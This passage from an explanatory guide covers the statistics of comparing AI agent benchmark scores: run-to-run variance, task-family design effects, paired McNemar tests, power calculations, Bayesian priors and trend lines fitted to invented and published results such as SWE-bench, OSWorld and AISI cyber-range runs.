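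The evaluator also needs at least two runs to separate B from W. Without that separation, the standard error for these tasks alone is unknown, though it can't be more than the 11.1 points for tasks of this kind. Estimating pass^k requires repeated runs too. Two or three runs give only a rough idea of how the variance divides between B and W, however. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the intraclass correlation took 8 to 16 runs per question to stabilize for simpler questions, and possibly more than 32 for complex ones.

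### What ten passes through one benchmark look like

The largest direct measurement of run-to-run variation comes from coding. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two randomness settings, and ran all 500 tasks ten times with each combination.

An evaluator who ran only one of those ten passes could have reported quite different scores, depending on the pass. The gap between the best and worst pass was 2.2 points for the steadiest combination and 6.0 for the least steady. Across combinations, the standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. All ten passes used the same tasks, so these figures don't include uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

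Run-to-run variation would be much larger on a small test, because the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of tasks. If the tasks were equally variable, the standard deviation on 20 tasks would be √(500/20) = 5 times that on 500. The median standard deviation would rise from 1.5 points to 7.5, close to the 7.0 in the invented example, and the full range would be 3.5 to 9 points.

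Turning off random sampling didn't make the OSWorld agents consistent. Bjarnason and colleagues also found that scores varied just as much, and sometimes more, when they set the model's *temperature*, which controls this randomness, to zero. One agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The remaining differences come from how the servers round numbers, split up calculations and group requests from different users.

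Tiny differences can determine whether a run succeeds. In two runs at temperature zero, an agent had to change how Django, a web framework, handles lists of pages. Its first 93 tokens were identical in both runs. Then, in one run, the agent searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched the whole folder and succeeded.

Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the evaluator measures. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. For tracking progress, it is better to run each model at the setting people will use and accept some random variation in its score.

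These models were all openly available and scored roughly 16% to 64%. A stronger model that solves most tasks every time should vary less on the same benchmark, because pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is small when pᵢ is close to 1.

### Tasks that resemble one another

The variance formula assumes that the evaluator chose each task independently. But an evaluator who needs twenty tasks may write four about expense claims, four about scheduling and so on. An agent that can't read the calendar program will probably fail all the scheduling tasks, so those four results give less information than four unrelated ones would.

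Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of tasks in each family and ρ is the correlation between results on two tasks from the same family. If ρ is 0, one result says nothing about the other, and if it is 1, they always match. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective number.

If C's twenty tasks form five families of four and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so the twenty tasks count as about 10.5 independent ones. The standard error rises from 11.1 points to 15.3, and the Wilson interval widens from 26–66% to about 21–72%.

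*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked this correction on real results. One data set consisted of school maths problems made from templates by changing the names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, because the typical ρ within a project was only about 0.04. Still, 40 tasks drawn from two projects gave only as much information as about 26 drawn at random, because the effect of even a small correlation grows with the number of tasks in each family, which here was twenty.

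Estimating ρ from a small test is hard. Qiu got good predictions for a typical new system on SWE-bench from the published results of just three earlier ones, but each had attempted 500 tasks. Twenty tasks in five families are too few to give a stable value. The evaluator can instead calculate the standard error with a low and a high value of ρ and report both results. For C, a ρ of 0.1 gives a standard error of 12.7 points and a ρ of 0.5 gives 17.6.

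The evaluator can also resample by task family, drawing five families at random from the five in the test, allowing repeats, and keeping all the tasks in each. The evaluator does this thousands of times, calculates the score each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. This accounts for the similarity between tasks in a family without an estimate of ρ, but it needs many families. In Qiu's tests, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench, they did so 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect worked better, and those intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time, but this relied on a ρ estimated from other results.

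The correction is unnecessary if the office does only these five kinds of work and any new version of the test would include all five in the same proportions, because the choice of families then isn't a source of error. Qiu shows how much this matters using maths problems sorted into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when each test used 12 groups chosen at random, but 99% of the time when every test kept the same mix of groups.

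### Models that estimate every task at once

A *Bayesian* analysis starts with a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each success rate is before any runs, and updates it with the results. If all rates are equally plausible under the prior, 9 successes in 20 give a 95% range of 26% to 66%, the same as the Wilson interval to the nearest percentage point. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for a single score.

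The Bayesian approach is more useful when the data have levels, such as runs within tasks or tasks within families. A *hierarchical* model estimates the overall success rate, the spread between tasks and each task's rate together, so results on the other tasks help to estimate each one. For example, C's average is 45% and its between-task variance is 0.15. If its task probabilities follow a beta distribution, a common choice for rates, its estimated chance of success on the next run of a task is 18% after one failure in one run and 5% after five failures in five runs, although the observed rate is 0% in both cases.

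Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which groups of questions shared a text, and compared a hierarchical model with several simpler methods. Only the hierarchical model's intervals contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size. But the simulated data came from the same distributions as that model's prior, which favoured it. When the true rates followed other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the textbook ones, which is weaker support for using them.

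With few runs, the prior can greatly affect the estimate. After 0 successes in 10 runs, a prior that treats all success rates as equally plausible puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at 24%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% and puts the limit at 17%. A prior equivalent to five successes in ten earlier runs puts it at 42%. If each task has only one run, the results contain no information about how the variance divides between tasks and runs, so the hierarchical model's estimate of this split comes entirely from its prior.

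The evaluator should therefore report results under at least two reasonable priors. If the prior for model C is based on the scores of models A and B and assumes continued improvement, C's estimate will partly reflect the trend the study is meant to test.

### Measured reliability is uncertain too

The number of tasks that give inconsistent results when repeated also depends on luck. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs. They called a task unstable if its five scores didn't all fall into the same band (pass, partial or fail), and found that 22 tasks (25.3%) were unstable.

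They then repeated 50 of the same tasks five times each with the same agent and settings. Of these, 23 (46.0%) were unstable, more than in the whole first set. At the first set's rate, about 13 would have been. The Wilson intervals for the two rates, 17% to 35% and 33% to 60%, barely overlap.

Part of the gap arises because five runs are too few to show how reliably an agent completes one task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five runs, which makes the task look perfectly stable, and a 41% chance of failing at least once, which makes it count as unstable. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which by a rough calculation is at least twice as large as chance would typically produce. Something may also have changed between the two rounds, perhaps on the developer's servers.

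The instability rate also rises with the number of runs. With ten runs instead of five, the task with a 90% success rate would look unstable 65% of the time, even though the agent is no less reliable. An evaluator should give both models the same number of runs per task and report an interval for each rate before claiming that a newer model is more or less stable than an older one.

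## Telling whether the newer model is better

In the invented example, model C solved 9 of the twenty tasks and model D solved 14. The 95% intervals for their scores, 26% to 66% and 48% to 85%, overlap. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is too large to put down to chance, so the overlap doesn't show that the two models could be equally good. The evaluator needs to test the difference itself, and the best way to do that is to compare the models task by task.

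### Why overlapping intervals don't show equality

Suppose two scores are independent and each has a standard error of *s*. Each 95% interval extends 1.96*s* on either side, so the intervals separate only when the scores are more than 3.92*s* apart. But the standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²), or 1.41*s*, rather than 2*s*, because independent scores seldom have large errors in opposite directions. A gap of 1.96 × 1.41*s* = 2.77*s* is therefore *significant* at the usual 5% level, meaning that two equally good models would show a gap at least that large only about 5% of the time. When the gap is between 2.77*s* and 3.92*s*, the difference is significant even though the intervals overlap.

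Two models that attempt the same tasks are even easier to tell apart, because a hard task tends to lower both scores and an easy one to raise both. In symbols,

variance of the difference = variance of new + variance of old − 2 × covariance,

and the covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed at the same tasks. Comparing only the totals throws this information away.

Models B and D, for example, solved 7 and 14 tasks, and their intervals, 18% to 57% and 48% to 85%, overlap. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two unrelated sets of results, gives a *p-value* of 0.056. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.) But if D solved all seven of B's tasks and seven more, a test that compares the models task by task gives a p-value of 0.016.

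Pairing results by question can substantially reduce the number of questions needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of language models on shared sets of questions. The usual formula for unrelated samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the formula for paired results.

### Counting gained and lost tasks

A *gained* task is one that the newer model solves and the older one did not. A *lost* task is the reverse. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, say nothing about which model is better, so the test ignores them. If the models are equally good, each task that changed is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. With *g* gained and *l* lost tasks, *n* = *g* + *l*, and *g* larger than *l*,

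p = 2 × [choose(n, g) + choose(n, g + 1) + … + choose(n, n)] / 2ⁿ.

The sum counts the ways of getting at least *g* gains, and doubling it allows for an equally lopsided result in the other direction. This is the exact McNemar test, or sign test. It suits agents because it accounts for how hard each item is, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it for the same reason to compare language models on Yiddish, one word at a time.

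Suppose D gained seven tasks over C and lost two. Then *n* is 9, and the sum is 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 out of 512, or 9%. Doubling gives p = 0.18. If D had instead gained five and lost none, p would be 0.06. The totals are 9 and 14 in both cases, so a test on the totals alone gives 0.20 either way.

Five gains and no losses fall just short of significance at the 0.05 level. The smallest change that reaches it is six tasks, all in the same direction, which gives p = 0.03. On twenty tasks with one run each, a net improvement of five tasks therefore can't be significant, whatever the combination of gains and losses.

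The invented data give these results for every pair of models:

| Comparison | Tasks solved | Gained | Lost | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 to 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.38 |
| B to C | 7 to 9 | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| C to D | 9 to 14 | 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| A to C | 4 to 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.13 |
| B to D | 7 to 14 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| A to D | 4 to 14 | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |

No single release is clearly better than the one before, but D is clearly better than A. The three small gains add up, while chance affects a comparison of two models by about the same amount whether they are one release apart or three. The evaluator can say that the models improved over the eighteen months, but not which release brought the improvement.

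Pairing doesn't help in every comparison. A and D solved three of the same tasks, about as many as chance would produce given their totals, so their results are almost unrelated. For these two models, the test on totals gives a p-value of 0.004, slightly lower than the paired test's 0.006 in the table.

A p-value also doesn't give the size of the improvement, so the evaluator should report the difference with its own interval. For *M* tasks with one run each, the standard error of the difference is

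√( (g + l − (g − l)²/M) / (M × (M − 1)) ).

From C to D this is 14.3 points, and the interval runs from about −3 to +53 points around the observed gain of 25.

All this requires the result of each task, which most published scores leave out. Anthropic reported 78.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld and 83.4% for Opus 4.8. If we treat these as unrelated scores on 361 tasks, p is about 0.07. If the task results showed that Opus 4.8 solved 41 tasks that Opus 4.7 failed, and failed 21 that Opus 4.7 solved, p would be about 0.016. Even then, the test would show only that the difference wasn't due to luck, and the repaired scaffold could have caused it.

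The choice of test can determine whether a result near the threshold counts as significant. Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions that was significant by the usual approximation (p = 0.049) but not by the exact test (p = 0.054). The approximation is much worse with twenty tasks, so the evaluator should use the exact test and treat results with p-values just above or below 0.05 as uncertain.

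### Several runs at each task

If each model attempts each task several times, tasks no longer divide neatly into gained and lost. The evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. For each task, subtract the older model's success rate from the newer model's.
2. Average these differences. The result is the difference between the two scores.
3. Draw twenty tasks at random from the twenty, allowing repeats, and average their differences. Do this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

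Suppose C and D each make five runs at every task, and the differences are:

| D's successes minus C's, out of 5 | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| +5 | 2 |
| +4 | 2 |
| +3 | 2 |
| +2 | 2 |
| +1 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 |
| −1 | 3 |
| −2 | 1 |

The average difference is again 25 points, but its standard error falls from 14.3 to 9.5 points, and the interval from resampling is about 7 to 44 points.

The evaluator can get a matching p-value by flipping the signs of the task differences. If the models were equally good, each task's difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The evaluator therefore computes the average difference under every combination of signs for the fourteen tasks that changed. The p-value is the share of combinations that give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, which here is 0.02. With one run per task, this procedure is the sign test.

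As with a single score, the evaluator must treat the task, not the run, as the unit of analysis. Pooling all 200 runs instead would give a p-value below 0.001.

Resampling can also mislead on small tests. If D gained five tasks and lost none in single runs, no resample could contain a loss. The interval would run from 10 to 45 points, which excludes zero, even though the exact test gives a p-value of 0.06. The exact test is safer when only a few tasks have changed.

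Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues applied two paired tests to their repeated OSWorld runs. They used a McNemar test that counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all three runs, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in each task's number of successes by size and tests whether the increases outweigh the decreases. When they clarified the task instructions, Kimi 2.5's net gain of nine solved tasks was not significant on the McNemar test, but its successes per task rose significantly on the Wilcoxon test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a significant net gain of 22 solved tasks on the McNemar test but no significant change on the Wilcoxon test. An agent can succeed more often without becoming fully reliable on many more tasks, so the evaluator should choose in advance which of the two to test.

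### One long task, run ten times

Some evaluators use a single long task instead of many short ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs agents through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, the first model to do so. AISI then received a newer *checkpoint*, a later saved version of the same model. It completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

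There is only one task here, so nothing can be paired, and Fisher's exact test is the right one. It gives a p-value of 0.37, meaning that 37% of random splits of the twenty runs into two groups of ten would divide the nine successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. The success rate doubled, but ten runs each are too few to show that the newer checkpoint is better at this task. Given the older checkpoint's 3 successes, the newer one would have needed 9 for a p-value below 0.05.

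If the true rates are 30% and 60%, a comparison with ten runs per model would reach significance about 12% of the time. Reaching significance 80% of the time would take about 42 runs per model by the standard approximation, or closer to 50 with Fisher's test, which is conservative with small counts. AISI reported in July that a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, 84 runs would cost about $7,100, though runs with Mythos Preview may cost more.

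The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier one had never completed it. This makes a real improvement more likely, though 3 in 10 against 0 in 10 would give p = 0.21 on its own.

AISI also counts how many of the 32 steps each run completes, which separates a run that fails at step 30 from one that fails at step 5, although both count as failures in the completion rate. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. Comparing 3 completions in 10 with none gives p = 0.21. The six-step gap could be much clearer evidence, depending on how much the runs vary. If the standard deviation between runs were below about 4.7 steps, ten runs of each model would detect a gap that size at least 80% of the time.

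The shaded bands in AISI's charts show the range from the lowest to the highest run instead of the standard deviation. That range widens as runs are added, and some older models had only five full-length runs, so the widths of the bands can't be compared fairly between models. Readers could do the test themselves if they had the number of steps completed in each run.

Because the steps follow one another, a single obstacle can also stop every run at the same point, and an agent that learns to pass it may then complete many more steps at once. For example, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The step counts don't show whether the model lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. AISI treats its few simulated networks as weaker evidence than its 70 shorter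 tasks, and for the same reason a significant result on "The Last Ones" would mainly apply to that network.

### How many tasks or runs are enough

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose that on any office task, D has a 35% chance of doing better than C and a 10% chance of doing worse, a true improvement of 25 points. With twenty tasks and one run each, the sign test would detect that improvement only about a quarter of the time. The p-value of 0.18 is therefore weak evidence that D improved on C, and its failure to reach significance doesn't count against an improvement.

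Kotawala gives the formula for the number of tasks needed. For 80% power at the 5% level, it comes to

tasks needed = 7.85 × (share of tasks that change − gain²) / gain².

| True gain | Share of tasks that change | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 25% (gains only) | 24 |
| 25 points | 45% (35% gained, 10% lost) | 49 |
| 5 points | 20% (12.5% gained, 7.5% lost) | 620 |

The formula is approximate and underestimates the number of tasks needed when that number is small. In the first row, the exact test needs about 31 tasks. The last row is a bigger problem for anyone tracking neighbouring generations, because even OSWorld has only slightly more than half the tasks it requires.

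Several popular power calculators, including G*Power, report the number of questions needed for each of two separate groups. Kotawala also warns that users commonly multiply this number by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing, which gives about half the right answer. Telling 65% from 60% when the models' results have a correlation of 0.3 takes 1,028 questions, but this shortcut gives 515.

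An evaluator with a fixed task set can instead calculate the smallest difference the test can detect. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, does this at the stricter 1% significance level. Its five best systems disagree on only 3.6% of the 322 questions, so the smallest detectable difference between them is 3.6 points, more than the largest gap of 2.8 points. At the 5% level, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × √(share of tasks whose result changes / number of tasks). On OSWorld, if the result changes on about 17% of tasks between two models, this gives about 6 points.

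For repeated runs at a fixed set of tasks, the corresponding rule is

runs for each model = 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)².

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated how many runs such comparisons need in their study of agents that improve a program for predicting flight delays. The larger model's programs scored 0.0091 higher on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The standard deviation between runs was 0.0104, so detecting that difference takes about 21 runs of each model. Detecting the largest difference between two agents that used the same model takes 39 runs of each agent with one model and 113 with the other.

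They also calculated how often fewer runs would give the wrong ranking. One run of each model puts the smaller one ahead 28% of the time. When comparing two agents on the same model, three runs of each put the weaker agent ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. They made 156 runs of each model, 52 in each of three scaffolds, and found that the upgrade's effect was about seven standard errors from zero, enough to establish it beyond reasonable doubt.

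SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which average out much of the luck in a score. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on it takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Halving the difference to be detected always quadruples the number of runs needed.

The difference in these formulas should be the smallest one that would affect a decision, chosen before testing. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka applied the rule to the widest gaps they had already observed, and they note that this makes the result look better than it is. The figure of 42 runs for the cyber range has the same weakness, because the true rates may be closer together than 30% and 60%. Calculating a finished test's power from its own result doesn't help either, because that power is only the p-value in another form. A result with p = 0.05 always gives a power of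 about 50%.

### Why significant gains tend to be too large

When a test has low power, a real improvement reaches significance mostly when chance inflates the measured gain. The true improvement from C to D is 25 points, or five of the twenty tasks, but a gain must be at least six tasks to be significant. Every significant result will therefore exaggerate the improvement, and the average one will show a gain of about eight tasks, or 42 points.

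An evaluator who reports a gain only when p is below 0.05 will therefore overstate the rate of progress, even if each newer model reported as better really is better. The next comparison is likely to understate the gain, because the next model is compared with a score that was partly due to luck.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a difference between two methods that later fell to 0.0035, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. The original test's result was correct for the two runs it compared, but without repeat runs it couldn't show that the methods themselves differed.

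The evaluator can avoid most of this bias by publishing every comparison with its interval, whether or not the difference is significant. If a decision depends on the size of a gain, it is worth running both models again and estimating the gain from the new runs only.

### Comparing many pairs of models

Comparing every pair of models takes six tests for four models and 45 for ten. If the four models were equally good and the six tests were independent, at least one test would be significant at the 5% level 26% of the time. Tests that share a model aren't independent, so the true figure is somewhat lower, but still well above 5%.

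The Holm method corrects for running several tests. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer below 0.05. In the invented example, the p-value for A to D rises from 0.006 to about 0.04 (0.006 × 6) and remains significant, while the p-value for B to D rises from 0.016 to 0.08 (0.016 × 5) and is no longer significant.

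An evaluator can also start with a single test of whether all the models are equally good. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) uses Cochran's Q, which extends the McNemar test to three or more sets of results on the same items, before comparing pairs. For models A to D, Cochran's Q gives p of about 0.003. The test doesn't show which models differ, and it doesn't account for their release order.

Choosing one main comparison in advance is simpler than correcting for six. The invented study's written question was about A and D, so the evaluator can report that pair's p-value of 0.006 without correction and treat the other five comparisons as exploratory.

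Leaderboards seldom make such an allowance. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. Four gaps were too small for a test of that size to detect with 80% power, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The number rose to six after allowing for the similarity of questions on the same subject.

### When a newer model looks worse

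Many tasks change outcome when the same model is run again. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran agents twice on the same 278 short web tasks, such as setting a slider or picking a date. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots, scored 52.5% both times. Yet 48 of the tasks (17.3%) changed outcome, 24 from failure to success and 24 from success to failure. An evaluator who thought the second run came from a new model might have mistaken these changes for 24 new abilities and 24 regressions.

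The other agents were steadier but showed the same pattern. Guan and colleagues tested four models with two interfaces each. Total scores differed by at most 1.4 points between passes, while results changed on 2.5% to 17.3% of the tasks. Stronger agents generally had fewer changes.

In a small test, a model's verdicts on individual problems can change between rounds even when its total barely does. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in one round and 8 in the next, but it gave the same verdict in both rounds on only 11 of the 18.

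At the rate for GPT-5 mini, three or four of twenty tasks would change by luck alone, about half of them for the worse. D failed two tasks that C passed, which is about what an evaluator should expect even if D had lost no ability.

Overall scores can also fall by chance. Suppose a new model is truly 5 points better because, on each task, it has a 20% chance of passing where its predecessor fails and a 15% chance of failing where its predecessor passes. On twenty tasks with one run each, it will still score lower than its predecessor nearly 30% of the time. An evaluator who follows several releases with small improvements should expect to see an apparent decline eventually.

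Model E, which solved 13 tasks to D's 14, could be such a case. If it gained two tasks and lost three, p is 1. But the interval for the difference runs from about −27 to +17 points, so the result doesn't show that E is as good as D either. A company that wants to switch models safely should decide how large a decline it could accept and check whether the interval excludes a decline that large. With one run on each of the 20 tasks, the interval here doesn't exclude a decline of 10 points.

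To check whether a lost task is a real regression, the evaluator should rerun both models on it, say five times each. The original runs shouldn't count, because the evaluator picked the task for its result in those runs. If the older model succeeds five times and the newer one once, p is 0.048, which is just significant. If the older model succeeds four times instead, p is 0.21. An evaluator who checks several lost tasks also needs the Holm correction.

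A newer model can regress on measures other than the main score. In the flight-delay study, the larger model wrote better programs on average, but 12 of its 156 runs broke the rules or couldn't be scored, compared with 6 of 156 for the smaller one (Fisher's test, p = 0.22). Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rightly report these failures alongside the gain without claiming that the larger model is less reliable.

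### The probability that the newer model is better

A p-value of 0.18 is calculated on the assumption that C and D are equally good, so it doesn't mean there is an 82% chance that D is better. A Bayesian analysis does give the probability that the newer model has the higher success rate, but that probability depends on the prior.

For paired results, the newer model is better if the true share of gains among changed tasks is above one half. That share is unknown, so the table uses two priors for it. The flat prior treats every share as equally plausible, and the sceptical prior is equivalent to having already seen four gains and four losses.

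| Comparison | Gained | Lost | p | Probability newer is better, flat prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to D | 7 | 2 | 0.18 | 95% | 88% |
| C to D, if no task was lost | 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 98% | 91% |
| A to D | 11 | 1 | 0.006 | 99.8% | 98.7% |

From A to D, the test and both priors lead to the same conclusion. From C to D they seem to disagree, since a 95% probability sounds conclusive and a p-value of 0.18 doesn't. The p-value is larger partly because it counts extreme results in both directions, and partly because the exact test is conservative with so few tasks. The 95% also depends on the prior, and drops to 88% under the other one.

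The contrast is even wider on the cyber range, where the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 6 of ten runs and the older one in 3. With flat priors for both success rates, there is a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint is better at the task, although Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.37. Both are correct summaries of the same results. Someone who must choose a checkpoint today should take the newer one, because the evidence favours it and a wrong choice would do little harm, but more runs are needed before announcing that it is more capable.

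The claim that the newer checkpoint is better is also weak, because even a tiny improvement would satisfy it. The probability that its success rate is at least 10 percentage points higher is just under 80%. An evaluator who uses the Bayesian method should choose a minimum improvement like this in advance, as they would for a power calculation.

A prior that favours newer models is reasonable when deciding which model to buy, since most releases improve on the last. In a study of how fast models improve, however, some of the estimated progress would then come from the prior rather than the data.

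The approaches also differ on when the evaluator can stop adding runs. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance. Checking five times as the runs come in, and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. The Bayesian probability can be interpreted the same way whenever the evaluator stops, provided the prior is reasonable. But an evaluator who uses a flat prior and stops once the probability passes 95% will still declare equally good models different too often.

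It is safer to stop adding runs when the estimates are precise enough than when the newer model is ahead. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* proposes a Bayesian rule that adds runs where estimates are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned passes, the rule removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials. It stops less readily with weak models, for which a rare success matters most. The reduction would probably be smaller with twenty tasks, but an evaluator could still use the rule to move runs from tasks that both models always solve to tasks with mixed results.

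## Fitting a trend through a handful of models

In the invented example, no release was clearly better than the one before it, but model D was clearly better than model A. A trend line uses all four scores to estimate how fast the models improved. The uncertainty of that estimate depends mostly on the number of models.

### Why percentages need another scale

A straight line fitted to the four success rates, 20%, 35%, 45% and 70%, rises by 32 points a year. It passes 100% just over a year after model D and is below zero a year before model A.

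Equal steps in percentage points aren't equal improvements either. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of an agent's failures, while going from 90% to 95% removes half. Log-odds, the scale that Hardy and colleagues used, deal with both problems. For a success rate *p* they equal ln( p / (1 − p) ), which is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above, with no upper or lower limit. A gain of 1.4 log-odds takes a model from 5% to 18%, from 50% to 80%, or from 90% to 97%. Steady progress in log-odds therefore looks slow, then fast, then slow again on a chart of percentages.

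A model that solves none or all of the tasks has no finite log-odds. The usual remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to its count, though a logistic regression can instead use the counts directly. Either way, scores near 0% or 100% are unreliable. With the half added, going from 10 to 11 tasks out of 20 raises the log-odds by 0.19, while going from 19 to 20 raises them by 1.15, so one lucky run can look like most of a year's progress once models solve nearly everything.

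The scale also works only if a perfect agent would score 100%. If a tenth of the tasks have graders that reject correct work, the maximum score is 90%, and the evaluator should use ln(p / (0.9 − p)). For the invented models, this change lowers the line's value a year after D from 90% to 84%.

### The line through models A to D

| Model (invented) | Years after A | Success rate | Log-odds | Value on the line |
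|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20% | −1.39 | −1.41 |
| B | 0.5 | 35% | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| C | 1 | 45% | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| D | 1.5 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The evaluator fits the line by least squares:

1. The average date is 0.75 years. The squared distances of the four dates from this average add up to 1.25.
2. Multiply each model's log-odds by its distance from the average date, and add up the results. This gives 1.78, and the slope is 1.78 / 1.25 = 1.42 log-odds a year.
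3. Square the gaps between the points and the line, add them up, divide by two (four models minus the two numbers that define a line) and take the square root. This typical gap, *s*, is 0.18.
4. The slope's standard error is s / √1.25 = 0.16.
5. With only two independent gaps, the 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. It runs from 0.7 to 2.1.

In other words, the odds of success multiply by about four each year, and anything from two to eight is plausible.

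A year after model D, the line is at 2.15 log-odds, or about 90%. A *prediction interval* for the score of a model released then has to allow for that model's own distance from the line as well as for error in the line. Its standard error is

s × √(1 + 1/4 + 1.75²/1.25) = 0.35.

The 1 stands for the new model's own scatter and the 1/4 for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term stands for uncertainty about the line's slope and grows with distance from the average date. The interval is 2.15 ± 1.52, or about 65% to 98%.

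### Why more runs cannot replace more models

Two things move a score away from the trend. Some releases are better or worse than the trend would suggest, and measurement adds error of its own. If T is the variance from the releases and E the variance from measurement, then

variance of the slope = (T + E) / (sum of squared distances from the average date).

More runs reduce E but don't change T, and they don't add points for estimating the scatter. The next table varies only the number of models, keeping the typical gap at 0.18 and the models six months apart.

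| Number of models | 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|
| 3 | ± 3.3 |
| 4 | ± 0.7 |
| 6 | ± 0.24 |
| 8 | ± 0.14 |

Longer series also cover more time, which explains part of the gain. But seven models within the original eighteen months would still halve the interval, to about ± 0.36.

The published OSWorld scores show the same thing. In the maintainers' results with a limit of 100 steps, four Claude Sonnet models released from February 2025 to February 2026 scored 35.6%, 41.4%, 62.9% and 72.1%. The fitted slope is 1.6 log-odds a year, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.6. That interval is wider than the one in the invented example, even though OSWorld has 361 tasks instead of twenty, partly because the period is shorter. By a rough calculation, unlimited tasks and runs would narrow it by only about a fifth.

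### What one model can do to the line

Leaving out one of the four invented models, or adding model E, which solved 13 tasks at month 24, gives these lines:

| Models used | Slope (log-odds a year) | 95% interval | Line at month 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.42 | 0.7 to 2.1 | 90% |
| Without A | 1.47 | −3.2 to 6.1 | 90% |
| Without B | 1.45 | −1.4 to 4.3 | 90% |
| Without C | 1.49 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 91% |
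| Without D | 1.19 | −1.4 to 3.7 | 84% |
| With E | 1.10 | 0.4 to 1.8 | 82% |

The models at the ends of the series have the most influence on the fitted trend. The newest model matters most for a forecast, and the evaluator has had the least time to check it.

The row without C is the least trustworthy in the table, although it looks the most precise. Its interval is narrow because the other three models happen to lie almost exactly on a line, and with so few points the width of the interval is partly luck. Even the fit to all four models may look more precise than it is. If C's between-task variance is 0.15, as assumed earlier, luck in its single runs alone would typically shift its score by about 0.3 log-odds, more than the 0.18 by which the four points miss the line.

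A published estimate has shifted in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for one of its own models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that it also had data on models Anthropic hadn't yet released.

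### METR's time horizon

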